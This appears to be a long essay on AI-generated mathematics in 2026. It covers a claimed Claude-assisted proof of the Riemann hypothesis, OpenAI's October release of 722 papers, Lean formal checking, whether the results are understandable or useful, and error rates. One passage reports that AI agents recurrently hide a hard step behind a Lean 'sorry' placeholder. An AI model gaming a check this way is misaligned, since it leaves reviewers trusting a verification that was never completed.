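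Anyone who has proved a theorem of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then …" can now drop the "if" without reading the new proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) puts the number of published results that assume the hypothesis in the thousands. For example, Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error in the estimated number of primes up to x is less than √x · ln x / 8π for every x of at least 2,657. At a trillion, that allows an error of about 1.1 million. Computers had already confirmed the count for numbers of that size, but the bound now applies to all larger numbers too.

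Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on. In 1997 four mathematicians had deduced the ternary Goldbach conjecture from this hypothesis. Their argument is now a second full proof of the conjecture, besides Helfgott's.

One consequence that has been through a proof checker is Robin's inequality, which limits how large the sum of a number's divisors can be. The inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and someone had already formalized the equivalence. Maier reports that volunteers joined the two pieces of code and obtained a checked proof of the inequality.

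In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved, assuming a still more general Riemann hypothesis, that there are infinitely many primes p for which the decimal expansion of 1/p repeats only after p − 1 digits, as 1/7 = 0.142857… does after six. His argument needs the hypothesis for functions outside Dirichlet's family, so the November proof does not make his result unconditional.

### A proof that nobody could explain

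Thurston noted that experts came to believe Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from its high-level ideas, long before they could check the details. The case also showed the weakness of relying on ideas, because the version Wiles announced in 1993 had a serious gap that took him and Taylor another year to close.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had passed its checks within days, but as Maier wrote on 23 November, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end. Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered large parts of it.

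He and Claude had tried to write a readable version. It exceeded 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. Thomas Bloom said the length surprised him more than the claim itself.

The four-page note that Alpöge did publish contains some of the ideas. The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which requires showing that a certain equation does not have too many solutions. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution accounts for ten of them, there can be at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by taking derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so nobody knew how to do the same for the primes. Claude suggested replacing the repetition with a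 long chain of theta lifts, which are a standard way to turn a highly symmetric function belonging to one group into one belonging to another. The chain's length grows like the square root of the length of the sum over primes.

Within days other mathematicians had a map of how the pieces fit together. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, divides it into three stages:

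- The theta lifts and a great deal of other number theory show that a certain sum over primes stays below roughly √x throughout arbitrarily late stretches of numbers.
- A zero to the right of the line would make that sum too large somewhere in those stretches, so there is no such zero.
- By symmetry there is none to the left of the line either.

The second and third stages are fairly standard. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first.

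Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo tried to write an account in the style of classical number theory, with Claude, Codex and Google's Gemini as assistants. His draft, which he posted on the page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. He deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses, none of which he proves outright. A reader can therefore follow how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the inequality, but has to trust Lean for the inequality.

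In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026) of the University of California, Los Angeles, ranked this result and two others that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced on the same day by how "digested" they were. First came a new, human-readable proof that the Euler equations can break down with no outside force. The Navier–Stokes proof came second. Its strategy is broadly clear: it starts from an approximate solution found by computer and corrects it to an exact one. But the paper still needs a proper write-up. The Riemann proof came last. From an early look, it seemed to him to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a web of conjectures and theorems that connects number theory with the study of symmetry.

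### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Much of that length turned out to be avoidable. Jay (2026) writes in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese technology report, that volunteers first tried to delete code the main theorems never used. They could remove at most about 8 percent, and the trimmed version never compiled. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, including established theories that nobody had put into Lean before.

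On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a complete rewrite they had made with Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and a more readable edition with explanatory notes has about 300,000. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, but an ordinary computer can build the compact edition in an hour or two. Rubinstein found that the compact edition proves exactly the same five theorems and that six checkers accept it.

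Jay used the ratio of code to pages in the original to estimate that the compact edition would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. The estimate is rough because compressed code may need more explanation per line. Even so, a group of specialists could work through 1,300 pages in a seminar, which they could not do with 250,000.

The rewrite weakens the complaint about length but does not settle the one about understanding. A short Lean proof can be as opaque as a long one, because the shortest proof a checker accepts need not be one a person would find natural. Adding a readable text may not help either. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which showed that the written proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the Lean proof that came with it. The Lean check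 is therefore little evidence that the written argument is right.

### AI results that people have digested

Other AI results have been much easier to learn from. Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture consists of three polynomials in three variables:

```
F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

Together they send each point (x, y, z) to a new point (F₁, F₂, F₃). The Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches volume near each point, is −2 everywhere. Since it is never zero, one can undo the map in a small neighborhood of any point. The conjecture said that one could then undo it everywhere. But the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so one can't tell which of them the result came from.

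The counterexample takes a few minutes to check, but the check doesn't explain why it works. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, wrote that in this form it looks "like a massive miracle". The determinant could have had 1,329 non-constant terms, and all of them vanish. A general polynomial of this degree in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a blind search would be very unlikely to find such a map. Other people then found a geometric explanation, which Tao rewrote with as few unexplained coincidences as he could. He started from a curved three-dimensional shape inside a larger space, where a suitable map is easier to find, then used a polynomial change of variables to flatten the shape into ordinary three-dimensional space. His post appeared within days of the counterexample's announcement.

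The counterexample also narrowed the question to when the conjecture does hold. Tao noted that it was still open in two dimensions. In September a Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), pointed to a new paper involving the mathematician Ofer Gabber, which proves the conjecture for maps that take a space almost one-to-one into another space and then drop one coordinate. The same user would trust the paper over an AI-generated one of the same length. The work may have had nothing to do with Claude's discovery, but a counterexample makes this kind of theory more useful, because such results show where the conjecture still holds.

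OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture likewise overturned a belief that had guided people's intuition. Erdős had shown that a suitably scaled square grid of n points has slightly more than n pairs at distance one, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The number of such pairs in the counterexample exceeds n by a factor of a fixed power of n, so the grid is far from the best pattern.

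The richest case is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis from the October release. Before it, nobody could rule out zeros arbitrarily close to the line with real part 1, which would produce waves in the prime count almost as large as the count itself. The new theorem establishes a zero-free strip next to that line. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) summarizes the result as placing the zeros at most 3/8 away from the critical line, so their real parts are at most 7/8. For the primes up to 10⁴⁰, of which there are about 10³⁸, this limits each wave to roughly 10³⁵. The full Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to 10²⁰.

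Human experts had unpacked this proof within two weeks. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University, who considered it by far the most important thing AI had yet done in mathematics. The proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that it would. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who had pioneered some of the techniques with Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, described it as "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

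Radziwiłł also said that the vast majority of the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker theorem. If so, the full proof in November led to fewer new results than its fame suggests, and more of its value depends on whether people can learn something from the argument.

### Who has to do the explaining

Sophie Huiberts, a mathematician who works on optimization, thinks the person who proves a theorem owes the field an explanation. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) says the explanation must at least cover what the prover did, which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. Journals have always sent back papers that don't do this, and ideas don't enter the canon until someone explains them properly. By that standard, the October release is bad in a familiar way, and mathematicians don't need a new theory of AI to judge it.

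Other people have taken on much of the work. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite OpenAI's papers and complete their citations. Volunteers will probably start with the papers that interest them most, so many of the 372 groups may go unread for a long time.

Academic credit goes to whoever proves a theorem first. In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, argues that proofs used to be a good proxy for understanding because a person could rarely produce one without the other, and that AI has broken this link. He proposes giving new and compelling "motivated explanations" the kind of credit that solutions to open problems have had. A motivated explanation lets the reader see why each step was worth trying. Universities would find these explanations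 harder to judge than theorems, but hiring committees already make vaguer judgments.

The Unique Games Conjecture shows how much an explanation can matter. Computer scientists had already worked out many of its consequences. One concerns splitting a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them. A method from 1995 always gets at least 87.8 percent of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that no efficient method can guarantee more unless P = NP. The proof establishes this and many similar results. But Moshkovitz also wanted to know why such problems are hard, and that is very difficult to learn from the paper.

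### Human proofs have also taken years to digest

A proof that nobody understands when it appears can still contain a theory, as one did in 1952, when Kurt Heegner, a German schoolteacher, published a solution to a problem that went back to Gauss. The problem asks which negative numbers have a square root that can be added to the rational numbers without losing unique factorization into primes. Nine were known, and Heegner proved that there is no tenth. Experts found his paper obscure, believed it had a serious gap and ignored it. Only after Harold Stark proved the result in the 1960s did people reread the paper and find that Heegner had been essentially right. Bryan Birch then developed one of its ideas, overlooked for more than 15 years, into what are now called Heegner points, which became a central tool in the study of elliptic curves.

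The classification of finite simple groups is a more extreme case. It took many people many years, and according to Quanta Magazine, no human had ever understood all of it. When Axiom Math formalized it in 2026, the company found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers.

These examples do show that mathematicians normally take a long time to absorb such proofs. But each part of the classification had at least one author who understood it and could answer questions about it. In November, no one could do this for the hardest part of the Riemann proof. If thousands of smaller results arrive in the same state, mathematics could end up with a large literature that is correct and searchable but that no community of people knows well.

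AI can also help explain proofs. The rewrite of the Riemann proof took five days, and Rubinstein's unfinished guide took two. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Brian Conrad, a number theorist, had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Models that can find errors in a proof this long can presumably also help students identify its key steps.

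In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) proposed trying this deliberately. After the autumn's work on ruling out Siegel zeros (hypothetical zeros of Dirichlet L-functions very close to 1), he invited people to explore the arguments through Heegner's old problem, which is closely related and whose answer, nine, is already known. The aim was to use AI to improve human understanding rather than replace it.

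### Whether AI only solves problems

Theory has often come from attempts to solve particular problems. *Problem solvers and theory builders* quotes a passage from Harris's book *Mathematics without Apologies* in which he counts Alexander Grothendieck and Robert Langlands among the most ambitious theory-builders. Yet he says everything they built "was addressed to specific problems with ancient roots". If problems guide the growth of theories, solving more problems should help build theory.

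Grothendieck and Langlands built theories because simpler methods had failed, and people had years to look for better concepts. An AI model that can prove a result with existing tools removes some of the pressure to develop new concepts. If a machine had settled Fermat's Last Theorem in 1980 with a very long calculation, fewer people might have spent the next 15 years on modular forms. But the Riemann proof needed much of the theory that people built over the past half century, so the models still rely on theory.

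After the Navier–Stokes announcement, Buckmaster spoke of "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) asks whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people say of chess. The comparison works for a fixed list of open problems but less well for mathematics as a whole, because mathematicians, unlike chess players, are always inventing new games by choosing definitions and asking new questions.

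The claim that AI only solves problems was probably fair in July, when its best-known results were isolated counterexamples, but by the autumn it was too strong. Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372 groups in the October release, and most of the others are general proofs. The quasi-Riemann proof connected ideas that experts had not thought to combine, and making such connections is part of building theory. Claude also seems to have contributed a new method, the long chain of theta lifts.

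Other people have not yet taken a new concept from these results and used it on their own problems. Most of the results are only weeks old, and Wiles's successors needed seven years to extend his method to all elliptic curves. Alpöge expects his argument to also cover a wider family of functions, including the ones Hooley needed. If number theorists learn to use Claude's chains for that extension, and then for questions unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis, the proof will have given them a broadly useful method, as Wiles's did.

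## The case that the results are concrete and will be used

Much of the mathematics that phones and hospital scanners rely on had no practical use when someone first proved it. People who see AI's results as concrete often cite this history and think it unreasonable to demand applications within months. Some add that solving a problem is worthwhile even if no one ever applies the result.

### Theorems as a public good

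András Juhász, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, argues for this view in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He was answering people who want to reserve certain problems for humans, or ban AI from mathematics altogether, because they value the slow work of coming to understand something. Juhász asks readers to imagine cancer researchers saying that AI could find a cure within weeks, but that what really matters is the experience of running the experiments.

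Juhász then argues that if solving these problems has no value for the wider public, it is hard to explain why anyone should pursue them, and if it does have value, keeping AI away from them deprives the public of some of that value. He believes the problems are important, and notes that researchers have already applied several branches of mathematics, including the study of partial differential equations, to detecting and treating cancer.

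A theorem is also a public good in the economist's sense. Any number of people can use it without using it up, and its discoverer can't charge them, because patents generally don't cover theorems. The October results also took little computing to produce. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the average computing used per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The company had tried roughly 11 problems for each group of results it released, so if failed attempts took as much computing as successful ones, the figure would be closer to 32 hours. Neither figure includes the cost of training the model or the time people will spend reading the papers. But with so little computing per result, only a few of the results need to become useful to justify producing the whole collection.

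The comparison with cancer has a weakness, because a cure helps a patient even if no doctor knows why it works, while a theorem helps only once someone builds something with it. Aspirin, for example, went on sale in 1899, but John Vane didn't explain how it relieves pain until 1971. A problem can also be worth funding partly for the skills and ideas people develop while working on it, even if its answer is less urgent than a cure. Still, the dilemma is a good argument against a ban, because supporters of a ban would have to name a public benefit large enough to make up for the lost theorems.

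A result can also be of concrete use to researchers before it is useful to anyone else. In 2007 Scott Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked, roughly, whether a quantum computer could quickly carry out any operation if it could look up answers in the right table. Most experts expected the answer to be no, but the October release contains a proof that it is yes, so researchers can stop trying to prove the opposite. Aaronson thinks the result could have implications for questions such as how hard it is to decode the radiation from a black hole, provided that someone finds an efficient way to construct the table.

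### What Aaronson expects

In September OpenAI wrote that "novel discoveries may result in a wide range of applications". When it released the October results, it named no application, but said it hoped to enable further progress in mathematics and promised to fund workshops on understanding the major results. The economist Joshua Gans went further in *OpenAI drops a bomb on maths* (2026), calling 6 October "probably the biggest day of scientific advancement in history", although he found the results hard to evaluate and was relying on what other people said about them.

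Aaronson was more careful, writing three days after the release that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results. One of his examples was a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is widely used in audio, imaging and radio. For n measurements, the standard method takes time proportional to n log n. The new one lowers this to about n (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a billion measurements, even if the new method had no extra overhead, it would save about one part in three trillion of the running time. To halve the time, n would have to be so large that its number of digits would itself be three trillion digits long.

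Aaronson nevertheless thinks that anyone who harps on this doesn't understand what mathematical progress looks like. He has no doubt that if mathematicians understood the clever ideas in all 372 groups, they could do many new things with them, some of practical value. For instance, an idea from the useless Fourier algorithm might work well elsewhere.

Aaronson's prediction depends on someone understanding the papers. The economist Filipe Campante makes the same point in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less* (2026), and concludes that experts who can work out what an AI model has done may become more valuable. The prediction is also hard to disprove, because Aaronson gives no date and doesn't say how many of the ideas he expects to prove useful. The obvious test is to look at what happened to older theorems.

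### How long earlier theorems waited

Number theory is the best-known example. In 1940 Hardy wrote that nobody had found a warlike purpose for it, and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT used a theorem that Leonhard Euler had published in 1763 to devise RSA, a code that lets people exchange secrets without first agreeing on a key. A toy version works like this:

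1. The owner picks two primes, 3 and 11, and keeps them secret. She publishes their product, 33, and an exponent, 3.
2. Someone who wants to send her the number 4 raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, and sends the remainder after division by 33. That is 31.
3. The owner raises 31 to the power 7 and again takes the remainder after division by 33. She gets 4 back.

The 7 works because 3 × 7 = 21, which is one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Euler's theorem implies that two exponents related this way undo each other. Anyone who knows the primes can calculate the 7, but an eavesdropper knows only their product and has to factor it first. Factoring is easy for 33 but extremely hard if each prime has hundreds of digits.

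The wait was shorter for CT scanning. Radon published the mathematics behind it in 1917, and Godfrey Hounsfield's machine made the first CT scan of a patient in 1971.

Denys Dutykh, an applied mathematician, gives another example in *Applied mathematics has met the machine before* (2026). Richard Courant, Kurt Friedrichs and Hans Lewy wanted to prove that certain equations have solutions, so they approximated the equations on a grid. In 1928 they published a condition for the approximation's time steps, which must be short enough that nothing crosses more than about one grid cell per step. If waves travel at 50 meters per second and the cells are 10 kilometers wide, each step can last at most 200 seconds. The first computer weather forecast, in 1950, had to meet the same condition. Dutykh adds that applied needs also led to theorems.

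A more recent case is compressed sensing, a way to reconstruct an image from far fewer measurements than its size would seem to require. Terence Tao and others published the central theorems in 2006, and US regulators cleared MRI scanners that use the technique in 2017.

| Mathematics | Practical use | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Euler's theorem, 1763 | RSA encryption, 1977 | 214 years |
| Radon's formula, 1917 | First CT scan of a patient, 1971 | 54 years |
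| Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy's condition, 1928 | First computer weather forecast, 1950 | 22 years |
| Compressed sensing, 2006 | Clearance of MRI scanners, 2017 | 11 years |
| Euclid's theorem on perfect numbers, about 300 BC | None known | About 2,300 years so far |

The last row is a theorem that no one has found a use for. A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors; for example, 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Euclid proved that whenever 2ᵖ − 1 is prime, multiplying it by 2ᵖ⁻¹ gives a perfect number. For p = 3, this gives 7 × 4 = 28.

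The lags are inexact because they depend on which earlier result is counted. RSA also relies on a special case of Euler's theorem that Pierre de Fermat stated in 1640, and on the arithmetic of remainders that Carl Friedrich Gauss set out in 1801. The lags from those dates are 337 and 176 years.

A theorem that came before a technology also doesn't always deserve credit for it. Cormack had to rediscover Radon's mathematics, and Hounsfield's first scanner used a different method to reconstruct its images. The theorems of compressed sensing influenced engineers, but only loosely. Ben Recht, who worked on the subject, recalls in *Applied Pure Mathematics* (2026) that the theorems always relied on assumptions about reality that nobody could verify, or required measurement systems that were too costly or impractical. He still found that they helped people design algorithms and see what was possible.

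### Why a list of successes misleads

Someone who draws up such a table usually starts from a working technology and looks for the mathematics behind it, which almost guarantees a success in every row. Suppose mathematicians prove 1,000 theorems in a year and ten of them eventually lead to useful technology. A historian who starts from those technologies finds a useful theorem every time, but someone who picks one of the 1,000 theorems at random on the day it appears has a 1 percent chance of picking a useful one.

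The method also underestimates the wait, because it leaves out theorems that no one has used yet, and these may have waited longest. For the same reason, the table can't show that lags are shrinking, even though they fall steadily from 214 years to 11. A theorem from 2006 can appear in it only if it was used within 20 years, so one that will take 54 years, as Radon's did, won't appear until 2060.

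A fairer test would trace what became of every theorem published in a few journals in, say, 1950, including those that led nowhere. Even that would miss the kind of contribution Recht describes, where mathematics shapes an engineer's thinking but no specific theorem goes into the product.

Defenders of pure mathematics can fairly reply that the typical theorem may well have no practical value, but the average can still be high if a few theorems are enormously useful. Encryption based on number theory protects much of online commerce, which could make up for a great many results like Euclid's. This argument supports funding mathematics as a whole, but gives much less support to a prediction about any particular result or batch of 372.

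### Attempts to put a price on mathematics

A few studies have tried to measure what mathematics is worth to a whole economy. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds mathematical research in the United Kingdom, commissioned one from the consulting firm Deloitte. The resulting report, *Measuring the Economic Benefits of Mathematical Science Research in the UK* (2013), credited such research with 2.8 million jobs in 2010 and £208 billion of economic output that year, about 16 percent of the national total.

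To get these figures, Deloitte listed 70 occupations whose members do mathematical research or directly use tools that came from it, and decided what share of each to count. It included all 327,500 software professionals and all 22,600 pilots and flight engineers, but only 10 percent of doctors and 5 percent of marketing and sales managers. Nurses and bookkeepers were on the list, but it counted none of them. Deloitte acknowledged that these adjustments were partly subjective. It then used a model of the British economy to estimate how much the people it counted produced.

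This measures the output of people whose jobs use mathematics, most of it old. Pilots would keep flying if mathematicians stopped proving theorems. Their work also depends on physics, metallurgy and meteorology, and crediting each of those subjects with output in the same way would soon produce a total larger than the whole economy.

Measuring the value of research requires comparing the economy with what it would have been without that research. Deloitte considered a detailed comparison unnecessary because mathematics is so deeply embedded in economic activity. It also wrote that forecasting the commercial revenue from recent research isn't feasible, and valuing the October release would require such a forecast.

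The Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, a British body, has since updated the estimate twice. For 2023 it found 4.2 million workers and a contribution of £495 billion, as reported in the London Mathematical Society's *Mathematical sciences contribute £495 billion a year to the UK economy*. The Academy's *Economic contribution of the UK mathematical sciences* refined the method and used newer data, and for 2024 it found 5.11 million workers but only £489 billion. The workforce can hardly have grown by 900,000 in a year, so most of the difference must come from the changes in method and data.

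The Academy also estimates that a 1 percent increase in the number of these workers could be worth £5 billion, which is almost 1 percent of the total. But most of those people would otherwise have had other jobs. According to the London Mathematical Society's *Maths*, people in mathematical occupations are 27 percent more productive than other workers. If 51,000 average workers moved into mathematical jobs and became as productive as the people already there, the net gain would be about £1 billion. That might be a good reason to train more engineers and programmers, but it doesn't measure the economic value of new theorems.

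### Whether AI can shorten the wait

If AI models can prove theorems, they may also be able to find uses for them. Aaronson mentions that people could leave both understanding and applying the theorems to AI, though he would rather keep human understanding at the center. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, is more enthusiastic. He says in Axios' *AI is changing math* that many aspects of science combine engineering and mathematics, and he expects that models could be "once-in-a-generation scientists for key scientific fields" within 12 months.

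A shorter wait would be valuable. Economists usually value a distant benefit less than an immediate one. If they discount it by 3 percent a year, £1 billion that arrives in 54 years is worth about £200 million today, compared with about £740 million if it arrives in ten years.

Part of the historical lag seems to come from people not knowing about each other's work. In 1970 James Ellis, at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, realized that two people could in principle communicate secretly without sharing a key beforehand, but his colleagues couldn't find a mathematical method for doing it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had studied number theory, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening. His solution, which GCHQ kept secret until 1997, was essentially RSA. A model with access to both Euler's theorem and Ellis's problem might have found the connection in 1970.

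However, this would have saved only three years out of more than two centuries. For most of that time, nobody was looking for such a code or had a machine that could run one. Even in 1973 the necessary computers were expensive, and as far as anyone outside GCHQ knows, the agency never used Cocks's method. Most people had no need for it until they began to shop and bank online in the 1990s. CT also depended on computers. Radon couldn't have built a scanner in 1917 even if he had known every application of his work, and Hounsfield's prototype later needed hours of computing to produce a picture.

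People who expect AI to speed up all of science can reply that it will also help invent the missing technologies. That is possible, but those technologies would still have to be built and tested. A stronger reply is that computers, networks and sensors are now everywhere, so applying a new theorem requires fewer further inventions than applying Euler's did. The same is true of old theorems, which are far more numerous. Matching them to problems that engineers already have could be worth more than proving new ones.

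Results about computation should be put to use soonest, because a programmer can try a new algorithm on existing machines the day it appears. If AI shortens the lag between a result and its use, it should do so first in software.

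## How many of the results hold up when checked

OpenAI published the October results before any journal had refereed them, and has since withdrawn a few of the papers. A proof checker has accepted a much larger number, and many of the rest still need a careful reading.

### What OpenAI published

The October release consists of 722 papers in 372 groups. Some groups are padded with near-duplicates. In *What the Machine Invented* (2026), an AI-assisted reading of 38 prominent groups, Xie notes that one group, about fluid flows that can imitate a computer, contains nine closely related manuscripts. The number of groups is therefore a better guide to how much is new than the number of papers, which most headlines used.

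According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 percent of the groups and special cases for another 27 percent. The company also reported advances on three of the five remaining Millennium Prize Problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) pointed out that this does not mean it solved all three. One paper on the Hodge conjecture covers only abelian varieties with complex multiplication, a family of shapes with unusually many symmetries.

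| | Groups | Share of about 4,000 problems tried |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 372 | 9.3% |
| Full solution claimed | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Complete Lean proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

Some of the Lean proofs may be of special cases, so the last row is not necessarily part of the one above it.

### Counting the Lean proofs

Published counts of the formalized results differ. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 156 of the groups, or 42 percent. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), a French news article, had put the number at 162 of the 722 papers, or 22 percent, on 8 October. Quanta Magazine wrote in November that about a third of the results had come with formal proofs. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, described about half as unverified at release.

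The first two counts agree if most formalized groups have one formalized paper each. Timing may explain part of the remaining difference, since OpenAI promised to add formalizations as it obtained them. People also count different things. In Xie's sample, 19 of the 38 groups were labelled as having a Lean proof of the main result, and five others had one only for a companion result. For a group about Naimark's problem, a question about algebras of operators, the repository's catalogue lists no Lean proof, but its documentation reports a complete one.

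A Lean file can also be incomplete, because the command `sorry` stands in for a missing proof and lets people compile unfinished work. *AI and Math State of the Art* (2026), an unsigned briefing, lists hiding the hard step behind a `sorry` as a recurring failure of AI agents. Some formalizations have had other problems. In May, Meta announced that its AI had formalized 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta Magazine reports that the result was full of errors.

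The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis is much better supported. Leech and colleagues point to a replication of the Lean check, and the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own zeta function. When they wrote on 10 October, nobody had yet checked the formal statements for the release as a whole. That is usually far less work than reading a 200-page proof, so specialists should be able to manage it.

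### Errors in the papers without a Lean proof

OpenAI warned in its repository from the start that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow's guide to the computer science papers, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). The first issue appeared within a day, a sign error that led OpenAI to withdraw three papers on 7 October (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

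Another 14 papers needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. In November, Liu gave the same totals for withdrawn and repaired papers. Together, they make up 2.4 percent of the 722. The true share with errors is certainly higher, because people find mistakes only in the papers they read.

A mistake in one proof can also undermine others that rely on it, as the withdrawals showed. One of the most important claims in the release concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. OpenAI's 62-page proof that no algorithm can do this has no Lean version, and it depends on two other new results from the release. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed either. Xie found other proofs that would take a lot of work to check by hand. One, in topology,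 needs about 1,700 lines of calculation and a separate computation with 23,384 unknowns, and OpenAI supplied no code for it.

A team that includes Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, ran its AI proof-checking tool, OSVerify, on 11 of OpenAI's preprints, each claiming progress on a central problem. One agent breaks a proof into pieces and suggests possible errors, and a second decides whether each error is real and, if so, whether it is minor or substantial. The team found a nontrivial mistake in every preprint. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed them. The main conclusions still held after the preprints were revised.

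Liu has an interest in showing that the tool finds errors, though the experts' confirmation makes this less of a worry. The small sample is a bigger problem. If one in ten of OpenAI's papers had a fatal error, a random sample of 11 would still include no such paper about 31 percent of the time. The check is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's papers often contain mistakes, but weak evidence that fatal ones are rare.

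Review by other AI models is also weak evidence that a paper is correct. Liu and two co-authors had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been an open problem in number theory for more than 55 years. Two Claude models and OpenAI's Codex checked an early draft in twelve rounds and found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places and suggested how to fix it.

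Some of the October theorems have independent support:

- The November proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis covers all the functions in the quasi-Riemann theorem and implies it.
- Outside researchers have re-proved the release's faster method for multiplying matrices, as Maier reported in November.
- A preprint that Tanaka posted two weeks before the release gives the same answer to Naimark's problem, and OpenAI's paper acknowledges it.

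Papers written by people contain mistakes too. Axiom Math found 96 minor ones in 47 published papers. That count leaves out the papers in which Axiom found nothing, so it isn't an error rate, but it makes the mistakes in OpenAI's 11 preprints look less alarming. A bigger difference from ordinary mathematics is that hundreds of papers arrived at once and, as Liu notes, list no human authors, so a reader who gets stuck has no author to ask.

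About 216 groups had no complete Lean proof in the October count. Even if all of them were wrong, which nobody expects, the release would still contain about 156 new results.

### Why 9 percent and 45 percent can both be right

Leech and colleagues compare the October rate of about 9 percent with a 45 percent rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two rates come from different lists of problems, so the lower October rate is not evidence that the model had become worse.

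The choice of problems alone can change a model's success rate about fivefold, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 400 of the 4,000 problems are within the model's ability, and that it solves 360 of these and 12 of the other 3,600. Its success rate is then 372 out of 4,000, or 9.3 percent. On a list of 200 problems, half of them within its ability, the same model would solve about 90, or 45 percent. The rates would also change if OpenAI used more computing on each problem or counted special cases differently.

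A company that chooses its own problems can therefore honestly get a high success rate by leaving out those that look hopeless. If it publishes only its successes, outsiders can't calculate a rate. In August OpenAI released ten solutions, all with Lean proofs, and said that each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution, the same omission that Marcus complained about. If OpenAI had tried 100 problems at that price, each success would have cost up to $20,000 with the failures included.

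The October disclosures allow a better estimate. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of an average result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, the whole list would have cost $400,000 to $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per group of results. But the average may not apply to the most famous results. OpenAI says that the quasi-Riemann proof did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that the proof needed far more computing.

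### First Proof

A success rate is easier to interpret when outsiders choose the problems. In February 2026, 11 mathematicians, including Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, Lauren Williams of Harvard and Martin Hairer, began a series of tests called First Proof. They took ten lemmas, small theorems that lead to larger ones, from their own unreleased papers, so models could not look up the proofs. Everyone had about a week to submit answers, and the rules barred human mathematical help.

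The precautions almost worked, but Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that a proof nearly identical to the ninth one already existed and that an archived copy of Hairer's website contained a sketch of the first. The models in the team's own tests still failed the first problem.

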